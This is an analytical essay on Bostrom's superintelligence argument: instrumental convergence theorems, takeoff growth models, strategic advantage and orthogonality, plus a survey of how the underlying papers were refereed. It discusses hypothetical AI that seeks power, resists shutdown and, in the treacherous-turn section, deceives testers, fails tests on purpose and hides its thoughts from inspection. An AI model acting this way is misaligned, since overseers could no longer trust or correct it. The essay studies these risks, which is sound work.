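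*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes Turner and colleagues' result as a formal statement of Bostrom's thesis, but the result covers only part of the thesis. Turner and colleagues concluded that the agents they studied would generally avoid being shut down. They also conjectured that agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but their theorems don't prove this.

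Thorstad argued that even the shutdown result depends on how one draws the diagram. He replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states where the machine does harmless things such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 20 states and there are ten rooms, the best ending is in Dreamland in two-thirds of the orders. By the same reasoning, most machines would choose to enter Dreamland. A sensible machine would presumably regard Dreamland's states as much the same, but anyone who gives this answer can no longer rely on simply counting states. This is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability.

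Thorstad also objected that developers do not shuffle rewards. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most shuffles would make him a criminal. But he isn't law-abiding by luck, because he didn't get his values at random from his upbringing, and a machine doesn't get its values at random from training either. How reassuring this is depends on how close training gets to the goals that developers intended, which the theorem doesn't address.

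### Random desires and power

Gallow also treated goals as random, but he gave every possible world its own random score for how much an imaginary superintelligence called Sia would like it. The scores are independent of one another, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same expected value. Under these assumptions, if Sia makes a single choice between two options with different expected consequences, such as gathering resources and leaving them alone, it is equally likely to prefer either.

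With three or more options, Gallow found a bias towards those that leave less to chance. He measured this by

‖*P*‖ = √Σ*P*(*W*)²

where *P*(*W*) is the probability of each world *W* if Sia takes the option. Suppose one option has a certain outcome, another has two equally likely outcomes and a third has four. The formula gives 1, 0.71 and 0.5. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, Sia will choose these options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The average of several random scores is seldom extreme, so the certain outcome is the most likely to be the best of the three, and also the most likely to be the worst.

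This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list. Gallow thought that becoming more intelligent might leave more to chance, since Sia could not know what it would decide afterwards. When one decision leads to others, he found a bias towards options that offer more choices later, which is close to Turner's result. Behind the door, the machine can take the better of two random scores, while shutting down gives it only one. But Gallow found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. More choices are not the same as more resources, and Sia might also care how it spends its time. For example, if it wants to spend its time calculating digits of pi, it might not want to stop to take over the world.

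Gallow's assumption that the scores are independent is a reasonable way to represent total ignorance, but it produces very odd goals. If a machine wants paperclips and likes a world with 1,000 of them, it will probably also like a world with 1,001. Gallow's assumption rules out such patterns, so a typical Sia might love the first world and hate the second. His results are therefore a better guide to an agent whose desires have no consistent theme than to a paperclip machine. He accepted random desires for the sake of argument.

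In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney dropped the independence assumption. He required only that the probabilities not favour one outcome over another or rule out any range of goals in advance, and that the agent not be indifferent to everything. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes and probabilities. If one option allows everything that another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the first.

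Survival fits this description if a machine that stays on could get the same result as being off by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney thought all-purpose resources such as money and energy fit more loosely. He conceded that real options rarely include everything their alternatives offer, because choosing one thing usually means giving up another.

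When neither option includes the other, the choice may depend on the kind of goal. The simplest version of an example Tarsney used has three possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent exclude one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other two equally does best with the veto, which guarantees a good result, while the boost gives it a 4/5 chance of one. An agent that wants one particular outcome does best with the boost, which gives it a 3/5 chance instead of 1/2. Nobody can say which option offers more of the power an agent would want without knowing more about its goals.

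Tarsney thought the thesis would be more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. Such an agent could bring about nearly any outcome it liked, so few alternatives to seeking power would be as good. But in a world of many strong competitors, seeking power is risky and may require an agent to give up other things it wants, such as a quiet life. Bostrom's exceptions for technology and resources also make the thesis strongest for an agent without rivals.

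An agent can also gain power without taking it from someone else. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each of them has complete power over the toppings. Agents that want different things and refuse to defer cannot all have this kind of power, and Tarsney left open exactly when seeking it would require disempowering others.

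### Instrumental behaviour in trained systems

The behaviour of trained systems can provide a kind of evidence that these theorems cannot. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that in Atari games, avoiding death helps both an agent trying to finish the game and one trying only to satisfy its curiosity. Staying alive therefore serves two quite different goals, as Bostrom's thesis predicts. But this is almost inevitable in a game that stops when the player dies, so it is weak evidence about situations where an agent must give something up to survive.

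Language models are a less obvious case. The updated text of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 finding that models trained further to maximise the reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. This may show that models learn to seek power as a means to other ends, but it may also reflect the game, since a model will learn to seek power if doing so scores points.

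An agent can also gather resources without working out that they will be useful. Thorstad describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then caused deforestation in new surroundings by cutting them down too quickly. The first agent resembles one of Bostrom's in hoarding something useful for its task, but Bostrom's agent would stop collecting keys when extra ones no longer helped it open chests. This one had apparently come to value the keys for their own sake, so its hoarding came from a mistake in what it had learned, not from good planning.

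Thorstad thought that such mistakes would become less likely as systems grew more capable and trained on a wider range of material. He told GPT-4o, which he called far from the best model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives. The answer is good evidence that a model can understand the limits people take for granted when they set a goal, but weaker evidence about what a model would do. GPT-4o gave up nothing by refusing, and a deceptive model would have every reason to give the same answer.

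Developers could penalise any power-seeking they notice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that this may teach a system to hide it. Power often helps produce the results that training rewards, so the system may continue to seek it when nobody is monitoring it closely.

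## The 2014 book and the argument for catastrophe

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom joined the claims of his earlier papers into one argument that a machine might destroy humanity. He spread it over several chapters and admitted that it had loose ends. Its main premises are:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. Once machines reach the human level, the step to superintelligence may be fast.
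3. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.
4. Its final goal may have nothing to do with human welfare.
5. With almost any such goal, it would have instrumental reasons to take resources that people need and to remove anyone who might interfere.
6. Its makers may get no warning, because a dangerous machine would behave well in tests while it was still weak.

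Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence. The word "default" implies that people might prevent it, and much of the rest of the book is about how.

Bostrom had already argued in 1998 and in *Futures* that superintelligence was feasible, and he took the claims about alien goals and instrumental reasons from *The Superintelligent Will*. His 2003 paper on ethics had only briefly mentioned a fast transition and a first machine without rivals. He makes his main case for both, and for the warning about tests, in the 2014 book.

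If each premise were 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all six hold would be about 26%. This is not an estimate of the risk, partly because catastrophe doesn't require every premise. Several machines with bad goals could ruin humanity after a slow transition, and Bostrom gave a separate chapter to worlds with many competing systems. A fast transition mainly makes it more likely that one machine will face no effective opposition.

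### How fast the transition might be

Bostrom separated when machines will reach the human level from how long they will then take to become superintelligent, a transition he called the takeoff. Someone could think human-level machines are centuries away and still expect the takeoff to last a week. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for countries to negotiate treaties and train new experts. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, too short for people to do much that they had not prepared in advance.

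He conceded that a moderate or fast takeoff "lacks precedent outside myth and religion". The Industrial Revolution took decades at least, and the Agricultural Revolution took far longer. He still thought a slow takeoff the least likely of the three, for several reasons:

- **A missing insight.** If one idea is all that holds AI back, the machine that finally has it might jump from below the human level to far above it.
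- **Spare hardware.** Once the software works, its owners can buy more computers. A program that runs on a personal computer could have thousands of times more processing power for a million dollars.
- **Unread books.** A machine that read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but vastly faster, could master the Library of Congress within weeks.
- **A misleading scale.** People see a huge gap between a dull person and Einstein. Bostrom borrowed from Yudkowsky the idea that the gap is tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, so a machine could cross it quickly.

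The argument from unread books fits current systems poorly. It applies to a machine that reaches the human level before it has absorbed what people have written, but developers train language models on enormous quantities of text from the start. The hardware argument still partly holds. The computers that train a large model can afterwards run many copies of it, but Bostrom noted that a program needing a supercomputer would be expensive to scale up. The idea about Einstein is a good reason not to assume that the last stretch must be slow, but it can't show that the stretch is short, because nobody has defined the scale.

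### The growth model

Bostrom put these considerations into an equation:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

*I* is the machine's intelligence and *t* is time. *O* is optimisation power, the amount of design effort going into the machine, weighted by its quality. *R* is recalcitrance, or how hard the machine is to improve. Optimisation power comes from the machine itself, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the machine contributes more than everyone else. He called the equation "merely qualitative" until somebody specifies how to measure its quantities.

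In his first example, recalcitrance is a constant *k*, and the machine does all the design work with power equal to its intelligence. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and the solution is

*I* = *A*e^(*t*/*k*)

where *A* is the intelligence it starts with. This is exponential growth. If *k* is 12 months, intelligence doubles every 8.3 months and takes 6.9 years to grow a thousandfold. If *k* is one week, it doubles about every five days and grows a thousandfold in seven weeks. The model therefore cannot say whether exponential growth would be slow or fast without a value for *k*, and Bostrom had no way to measure one.

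His second example adds falling recalcitrance. Before the crossover, people apply a constant effort *c*, and the machine's capacity doubles every 18 months, which he thought roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. If constant effort brings ever larger gains, each unit of improvement must be getting easier, so he set *R* equal to 1/*I*. This gives d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, with *c* equal to (ln 2)/18, or about 0.0385 a month. When the machine adds its own effort, the equation becomes

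d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*

At the crossover, *I* equals *c*. If *y* is the machine's intelligence as a multiple of its level at that point, and *t* is the number of months since, the solution is

*y* = 2^(*t*/18) / (2 − 2^(*t*/18))

Intelligence doubles in about 7.5 months, as Bostrom wrote, and reaches 25 times its crossover level after 17 months and a thousand times that level after 17.97 months. Bostrom printed the last figure as 17.9, when intelligence would be only about 260 times the crossover level. At 18 months the denominator is zero and intelligence is infinite, but Bostrom said that physical limits would stop the growth before then.

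The infinity comes from the assumption about recalcitrance. In every row of the table below, the machine does all its own design work, and its power equals its intelligence. It starts with an intelligence of 1 and a recalcitrance of 12, with time measured in months, so the initial rate of growth is the same throughout.

| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Rate of growth | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
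|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | *I*²/12 | 6 months | 10.8 months | Just under 12 months |
| Stays the same | *I*/12 | 8.3 months | 2.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Doubles | 1/12 | 1 year | 9 years | 999 years |
| Quadruples | 1/(12*I*) | 18 months | 49.5 years | About 500,000 years |

The machine improves itself in all four rows, so self-improvement alone does not produce an explosion. Small differences in how recalcitrance changes also matter. If it fell by only 7% with each doubling of intelligence, intelligence in the equation would still reach infinity after ten years. If it rose by 7%, intelligence would take about ten years to grow a thousandfold and would never become infinite. Bostrom offered both examples as illustrations and claimed only that feedback tends to speed up a takeoff. The table supports that claim, but his stronger claim, that a takeoff will probably be explosive, depends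 on his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance.

### Thorstad's objections to rapid growth

Thorstad (2024) argues against those reasons in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through a sustained period of accelerating growth. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and doubts only that this growth would follow.

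Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and gave an infinite population by 2026.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A better angler catches more, but the remaining fish are still harder to catch, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the problem.

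A single bottleneck can also stall growth. If a machine could do nine-tenths of the work of improving itself instantly but could not speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. Building chip factories and generating electricity are obvious candidates for the slow tenth. Thorstad adds that some physical limits are already close, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

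His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

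The chess result is ambiguous because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds. Whether a machine's progress counts as linear or explosive depends on the unit, and neither Thorstad nor Bostrom has an agreed unit for intelligence.

Thorstad also disputes Bostrom's use of Moore's law. Bostrom supposed that roughly constant effort had produced regular doublings, but economists estimate that the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising. In Bostrom's equation, though, recalcitrance is the effort needed for a fixed amount of improvement, and a doubling in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971. Chips improved about three-million-fold over the period,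 so even with the eighteenfold rise in effort per doubling, the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If intelligence grew in proportion to transistors, Bostrom's model would still produce an intelligence explosion with the corrected figures.

The objection succeeds when combined with his point about computing power. If each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence rose eighteenfold, and on that trend growth would eventually slow. Moore's law supports Bostrom's argument only if intelligence grows as fast as hardware improves, and he did not show that it does.

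AI systems that help with AI research offer a more direct test. Bostrom pointed out that recalcitrance can be calculated from the design effort and the resulting rate of improvement. Machines that write code or run experiments add to optimisation power, and if they do a growing share of the work, the crossover is getting closer. But writing a large share of the code does not mean producing a large share of the progress. If programming takes half of a team's time and machines make it instantaneous, the team works twice as fast, but the remaining work prevents any further gain. Machines could write most of a company's code without its models improving any faster. The evidence would support Bostrom if improvement sped up by more than the added effort explains, or if machines also took over the remaining work, including the choice of what to try next.

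### Decisive strategic advantage

In Bostrom's argument, a lead in intelligence is dangerous only if it becomes a lead in power. A project or machine with a decisive strategic advantage could suppress all its competitors and form what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also be a democracy or a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves.

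To estimate how far ahead a leading project might be, Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the first satellites. The second superpower acquired each one between one month and five years after the first. Two projects would almost certainly not go through a takeoff together if it lasted days, but several would if it lasted decades.

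Bostrom gave an example of a takeoff of intermediate length. Two projects each need nine months to get from the human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. A lead of six months could therefore decide the outcome even though both projects were under way at once.

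This too depends on the growth model. In Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance, when the leader reaches a thousand times its crossover level, a rival one month behind has reached only about 25 times that level. With constant recalcitrance and *k* at 12 months, a leader one month ahead stays about 9% ahead forever.

Bostrom discussed several things that could narrow the gap, such as spying, imitation and governments taking over promising projects. He expected a powerful state to nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to a takeoff, if it noticed in time. But he thought a machine might keep secrets better than a company, because its parts would have no private interests and no rival could bribe them. This is plausible for a single well-designed system, but a project running many copies of a machine with imperfectly controlled goals could also have disloyal parts.

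Thorstad argues that slower growth would weaken this stage of the argument because competitors and governments would have more time to react and would face less powerful machines when they did. He notes wide agreement that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Someone who expects machines with only moderately superhuman abilities would have to explain how they could cause more harm than that, and financial chaos or a misfired weapon would not be enough.

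### From strange goals to extinction

After arguing that the first superintelligence could be unopposed, Bostrom turned to his two theses from 2012. The orthogonality thesis means that nobody can simply assume a superintelligence will be benevolent. He added that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would be technically much easier to build than one that values human welfare, so without special effort the first superintelligence might have a simple goal like that. The orthogonality thesis doesn't show how likely this is. His argument is persuasive if programmers must write the goal in code, because the pi goal takes a few lines and nobody has managed to specify human welfare. It is much weaker for systems that learn their goals from human examples.

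The instrumental convergence thesis then explains why a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi would have reason to harm people. With more matter and energy, it could calculate more. People might try to switch it off, and Bostrom wrote that they "certainly constitute physical resources". They also depend on farmland, air and water that the machine could use for something else.

Bostrom claimed only that the machine would have these reasons "in many situations". *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map for university students, turns this into the claim that all superintelligent systems are likely to want as many physical resources as possible, "no matter what their final goals". Bostrom's argument requires only one machine that has such reasons and faces no effective opposition.

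Programmers' good intentions might not prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which a machine meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbade it to touch the facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. A machine told to make people happy might put electrodes in their brains, and one told to avoid the pangs of a bad conscience might remove its own capacity for guilt.

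Bostrom thought that a machine whose only goal was to maximize its own reward signal might put most of its abilities into protecting its future reward. Even if it set the signal to its maximum and lost interest in the rest of the world, it would still have a reason to keep the signal there. He compared it to an addict, who still has to secure the next supply.

These examples show how hard it is to capture an intention in a short phrase, but they do not show that every possible goal has a disastrous reading. For that, Bostrom relied on the more general worry that people who cannot find a perverse way to satisfy a goal should still suspect that a superintelligence will, because it is better at searching. The worry is reasonable but impossible to refute, since no amount of failed searching by humans would count against it.

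### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argued that testing a machine in a confined environment and releasing it only if it behaved well could fail as a precaution, because behaving well in confinement is a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly machines alike. A sufficiently intelligent unfriendly machine would behave well in order to be released. It might even fail some tests deliberately to hide how capable it had become. Bostrom called the moment when such a machine became strong enough to stop cooperating the treacherous turn.

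Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their machine is dangerous, and a safe machine passes their test 99% of the time. If a dangerous machine is clumsy and passes only half the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 5%. If it is skilled enough to pass as often as a safe one, the chance stays at 10%, so the developers learn nothing from the test.

Bostrom argued that with AI, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and he imagined how experience could mislead a whole industry. In his scenario, driverless lorries crash and military drones kill civilians, and each time the remedy is a smarter system that makes fewer mistakes. After many years of good data, people conclude that more intelligence means more safety. They then wrongly apply that conclusion to a machine clever enough to understand its own situation.

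Bostrom argues that a machine can become dangerous without having plotted from the beginning. In one of his examples, its goal is to please the project's sponsor. For a long time it can do this only by being helpful and making money, so both its goal and its behaviour look good. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that it can please the sponsor more reliably by implanting electrodes in his brain. In another example, the machine accepts being shut down, and malfunctions in a reassuring way so that its makers will trust a successor with a similar goal.

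How much warning people get depends on how long the takeoff lasts. A machine must presumably think of deceiving its makers before it can do so flawlessly. If the takeoff lasts years, developers will work with many systems that are clever enough to try but not good enough to succeed, and they will catch some of them. If it lasts a few days, that stage might pass before anyone notices. Bostrom expected programmers to inspect the machine's internal workings as well as its behaviour, but thought a clever enough machine might suspect this and adjust its thinking. The machine would need unusual control over its own thoughts to do this, which is a separate ability from planning well.

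### Whether the argument changes its meaning of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think each is true when read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so they argue that the premises cannot be combined in one argument.

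To escape human control, they say, a machine needs the same kind of general intelligence as a person, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon consider whether one meaning of "intelligence" could serve for both parts of the argument, starting with general intelligence. They expect a machine with general intelligence to be able to question its goals, as people do, which makes it doubtful that it could have just any goals.

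Müller and Cannon then consider instrumental intelligence. A Go program is superhuman at finding moves but threatens nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They ask why a machine that could realise this could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled way to allow the first thought but exclude the second, and conclude that no kind of intelligence is both "general enough" to be an existential threat and "instrumental enough" to rule out ethical reflection.

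The best reply is that both premises can use "intelligence" in the same sense, to mean skill at prediction and planning across a very wide range of subjects. A machine with this skill could have all the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list, but they would affect its choices differently. It would act on the thought that it cannot win when switched off, because being switched off is an obstacle to its goal. It could also understand that people consider some things more important than Go, and use this to predict what they will do. Bostrom made the same distinction in the book. A superintelligence told to make people happy may know that its programmers never meant electrodes, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

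One of Müller and Cannon's examples supports this reply. They contrast a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who must keep redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general's intelligence is far broader, but she gives up the battle to serve a goal that has not changed. A machine could rethink its plans just as broadly without ever questioning its final goal.

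Müller and Cannon anticipate part of this. They consider a machine that has moral insight without moral motivation, and answer that anyone who relies on such a machine must show that it is possible. That demand is fair, and it leads back to the disagreement over whether moral beliefs can motivate. But it makes the argument depend on a disputed premise, which is a lesser fault than invalidity. They also accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, so they do not think their objection makes AI safe.

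### Reviews and later revisions

Academic reviewers took the book seriously, though some of their praise was conditional. Paul Thorn, a philosopher at the University of Düsseldorf, called it "a systematic and scholarly study" in *Minds and Machines*, the journal that had published *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that its subject would be a very important field of study if Bostrom's arguments were correct. *Machine Smart*, in the science policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, credited Bostrom with "a thorough treatment" and praised the range of his learning, from physics to mathematical logic.

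AI researchers were less comfortable with the book. Ben Goertzel, who ran an AI company, discussed it at length in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2015. By his account, Bostrom wanted heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps its restriction to a small group of government-approved researchers. Bostrom is more guarded in the chapter on strategic advantage. He predicts that governments would monitor or take over such work if they believed the danger was real, and considers how well they could do it.

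In a lecture at Gresham College, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) complained that Bostrom had declared AI dangerous "without any detailed diagnosis of the methods, goals and successes of AI". He contrasted Bostrom with Joseph Weizenbaum, who had built the chatbot ELIZA before warning people about it. The complaint barely weakens the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what could exist, regardless of method. It is much more serious for the growth model, because Bostrom wrote that different designs might have very different recalcitrance, so forecasting the takeoff requires the technical detail that Wilks found missing.

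Bostrom wrote in the book's preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", though he thought that ignoring superintelligence would be a worse mistake. His later work has changed his practical advice more clearly than his premises. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn call superintelligence a "speculative prospect" and ask which considerations should carry extra weight in policy if it arrives. The 2026 paper on timing is more favourable to an early launch than the book was. But readers have to supply their own probability that superintelligence kills everyone, so the paper neither defends nor withdraws the argument for catastrophe.

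## What review each publication went through

Reviewers discussed *Superintelligence* in academic journals after it went on sale. Referees read a manuscript before publication, while an editor can still reject it or ask for changes. Their reports are usually confidential, so the best evidence that a text had referees is often a line of thanks from the author or an editor's account of the process. A journal's general policy is weaker evidence, especially if it dates from a different decade than the text.

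In the table, "documented" means that someone involved recorded that the particular text was refereed. "Probable" means that the venue normally used referees and there is no sign of an exception. "Not established" means that the evidence does not show whether the text was refereed.

| Year | Text | Venue | Refereeing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | *International Journal of Futures Studies* | Not established | Bostrom lists it among his journal papers |
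| 2002 | *Existential Risks* | *Journal of Evolution and Technology* | Not established | The journal called itself peer-reviewed in 2015 |
| 2003 | *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | InterSymp conference volume | Not established | Bostrom lists it with chapters and proceedings |
| 2003 | *When Machines Outsmart Humans* | *Futures* | Probable | An undated description calls the journal refereed |
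| 2006 | Reprints of the 1998 paper and *Ethical Issues* | Two Addleton journals | Not established | A register approved one of the journals as peer reviewed in 2015 |
| 2012 | *The Superintelligent Will* | *Minds and Machines* | Documented | Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees |
| 2013 | Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* | *Analysis and Metaphysics*, a third Addleton journal | Not established | None specific to this article |
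| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Oxford University Press | Probable | The press's general rules |

### The papers of 1998 to 2003

The *International Journal of Futures Studies* is obscure. José Ángel García Landa's *A Bibliography of Literary Theory, Criticism and Philology* lists only one article from it, Bostrom's, and spells the journal's name slightly differently. Since the bibliography is about literary theory, it is weak evidence of what else the journal printed.

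The journal Bostrom cites has a different title from the *Journal of Futures Studies*, though the two are easy to confuse. The second volume of the *Journal of Futures Studies* came out in November 1997 and May 1998, according to its *Articles and Essays*, which would fit Bostrom's reference to volume 2 and 1998. But a matching volume number is not enough to treat them as one journal, so the refereeing policy of the *Journal of Futures Studies* doesn't show how anyone handled his paper. Any referee in 1998 would also have read a different text from the one now on Bostrom's website, which includes postscripts written up to ten years later.

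Bostrom introduces the journal papers in his CV by naming 14 periodicals he has written for, including *Nature*, *Ethics* and *Mind*, followed by "and others". None of his main papers on superintelligence appeared in any of the 14. By the end of 2003 he had published in three selective journals, *Mind*, the *Journal of Philosophy* and the *Philosophical Quarterly*. This is good evidence that he could satisfy demanding referees, but those referees were judging other arguments, mostly about probability and what observers can infer from their own existence.

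The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published *Existential Risks* in 2002. It described itself as peer-reviewed in the 2015 issue that carried Goertzel's discussion of *Superintelligence*, but this is weak evidence of its practice 13 years earlier. The same issue names the publisher as the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom had co-founded. The journal's referees may still be strict, but a journal published by that institute is not independent of him.

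Bostrom's CV lists his 2003 InterSymp conference paper under book chapters and proceedings, and its 2006 reprint under journal papers. A reader who saw only the reprint could easily conclude that the paperclip example first appeared in a philosophy journal. Some conferences send complete papers to referees, some send only abstracts, and some print whatever speakers submit. The CV does not show which of these InterSymp did.

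The evidence of review is stronger for *Futures*. An undated description on a third-party website calls it an "international, refereed, multidisciplinary journal". The journal received *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of Bostrom's book, in September 2014, received a revised version the following July and accepted it a week later. This evidence is from 2014–15, but a journal that had even a book review revised probably took some care over its main articles in 2003 as well.

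Bostrom notes that *Futures* organised a symposium around his article. The five commentaries had an advantage over referees' reports, because readers could see the objections, who made them and how he answered. But the commentators' job was to respond to the article, not to advise the editor on whether to print it.

### The Addleton journals

Addleton Academic Publishers, which has an address in New York, reprinted two of Bostrom's papers in 2006: the 1998 paper in *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* and the 2003 paper on ethics in *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*. In 2013 Addleton's *Analysis and Metaphysics* published Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis. That journal is separate from the well-known *Analysis*, which has published several of Bostrom's other papers and Dung's article on whether superintelligence must be moral.

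Tomasz Żuradzki and Leszek Wroński (2024), philosophers at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, called all three Addleton journals fake. Their article, *How a widely used ranking system ended up with three fake journals*, appeared that June on Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn and fraudulent research. Their faculty had started using Scopus, a database owned by the publisher Elsevier, to rank journals when deciding on awards and promotions. One of its measures, CiteScore, divides the citations a journal's papers receive over four years by the number of papers. The Addleton journals ranked third, fifth and sixth by CiteScore among 806 philosophy journals for 2023.

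Żuradzki and Wroński found that Addleton's journals cite each other heavily. Of the 541 citations behind the score of *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations*, 208 (38%) came from the same publisher. Journals in one field do cite each other, so this alone would not show that they were fake. The papers' contents were stronger evidence. Most followed one template, in which they reported finding between 170 and 180 suitable articles on a fashionable subject such as the metaverse, then narrowing these to between 30 and 35. Identical sentences about checking the quality of the evidence turned up about 270 times on Google Scholar, all in Addleton's journals.

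Many of the authors appeared to be invented. They gave addresses at institutes that do not seem to exist, thanked those institutes for numbered grants, and used an email domain belonging to an association at Addleton's address. The three journals shared one editorial board, and ten of its members were dead. A living member, Liz Jackson, said she had accepted an invitation to join but had never been asked to do anything. Scopus had already removed four of the publisher's original nine journals. In May 2024 Addleton announced that a company in India would take over several titles, including these three.

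This is strong evidence that the journals were not functioning as scholarly journals by the early 2020s. The article includes no reply from Addleton and no evidence about 2006 or 2013. Its citation figures cover 2020 to 2023, and few people were writing about blockchain or the metaverse when Bostrom's reprints appeared. A reader who had gone through the tables of contents of *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* commented under the article that the journal seemed fairly normal until 2020. That is one person's impression of one of the three journals, but it fits the dates of the other evidence.

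ERIH PLUS, a register of journals in the humanities and social sciences, had earlier approved *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* as peer reviewed, with a scientific editorial board. Its entry for the journal dates the approval to June 2015, nine years after the reprint and two years after Armstrong's article, which was in a different journal. Such approval is some evidence that a journal had a refereeing procedure, but not that it applied the procedure to every article. Addleton's web page for the reprint of Bostrom's ethics paper has a 2009 copyright line and a link labelled "Peer Reviewers". The publisher was advertising its use of referees, but a bad journal would also do this.

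Bostrom's CV lists ten pieces in the three journals between 2005 and 2011, not counting the reprint of the 1998 paper. In 2007 two of the journals each printed a short piece by him titled *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*. Referees checking for originality would presumably have objected, so this suggests that the journals were relaxed about republishing, but not that they were fake, since the author and the work were real.

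The reprints make little difference to the standing of the 1998 and 2003 papers, which had already appeared elsewhere. They should not count as a second endorsement, since nobody knows whether the journals had the papers refereed again. What happened to the journals later does not discredit the originals. Addleton's pages for the two reprints do not mention the earlier publications. The page for the 1998 paper gives Bostrom an Oxford address, so a reader who found only that page could think he wrote the paper at Oxford in 2006.

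The doubts matter more for work that first appeared in these journals, such as Armstrong's article and *What is a Singleton?* (2006), where Bostrom set out an idea that he used again in the 2014 book. Anyone who cites Armstrong's article as refereed support for the orthogonality thesis needs evidence of how the journal handled it in 2013. But readers can judge for themselves whether connecting an Oracle to a paperclip machine would produce a superintelligence that wants paperclips, however strictly the journal reviewed the argument.

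### *Minds and Machines*

*The Superintelligent Will* is the only one of the main works with direct evidence of refereeing. In its last footnote, Bostrom thanks several named people and "three anonymous referees" for their comments. It appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a Springer journal that specializes in this kind of paper. The journal's editor, Gregory Wheeler (2011), described it in *Editorial* as "a leading forum" for the philosophical side of computer science, AI and cognitive science, though he is not a neutral judge of his own journal.

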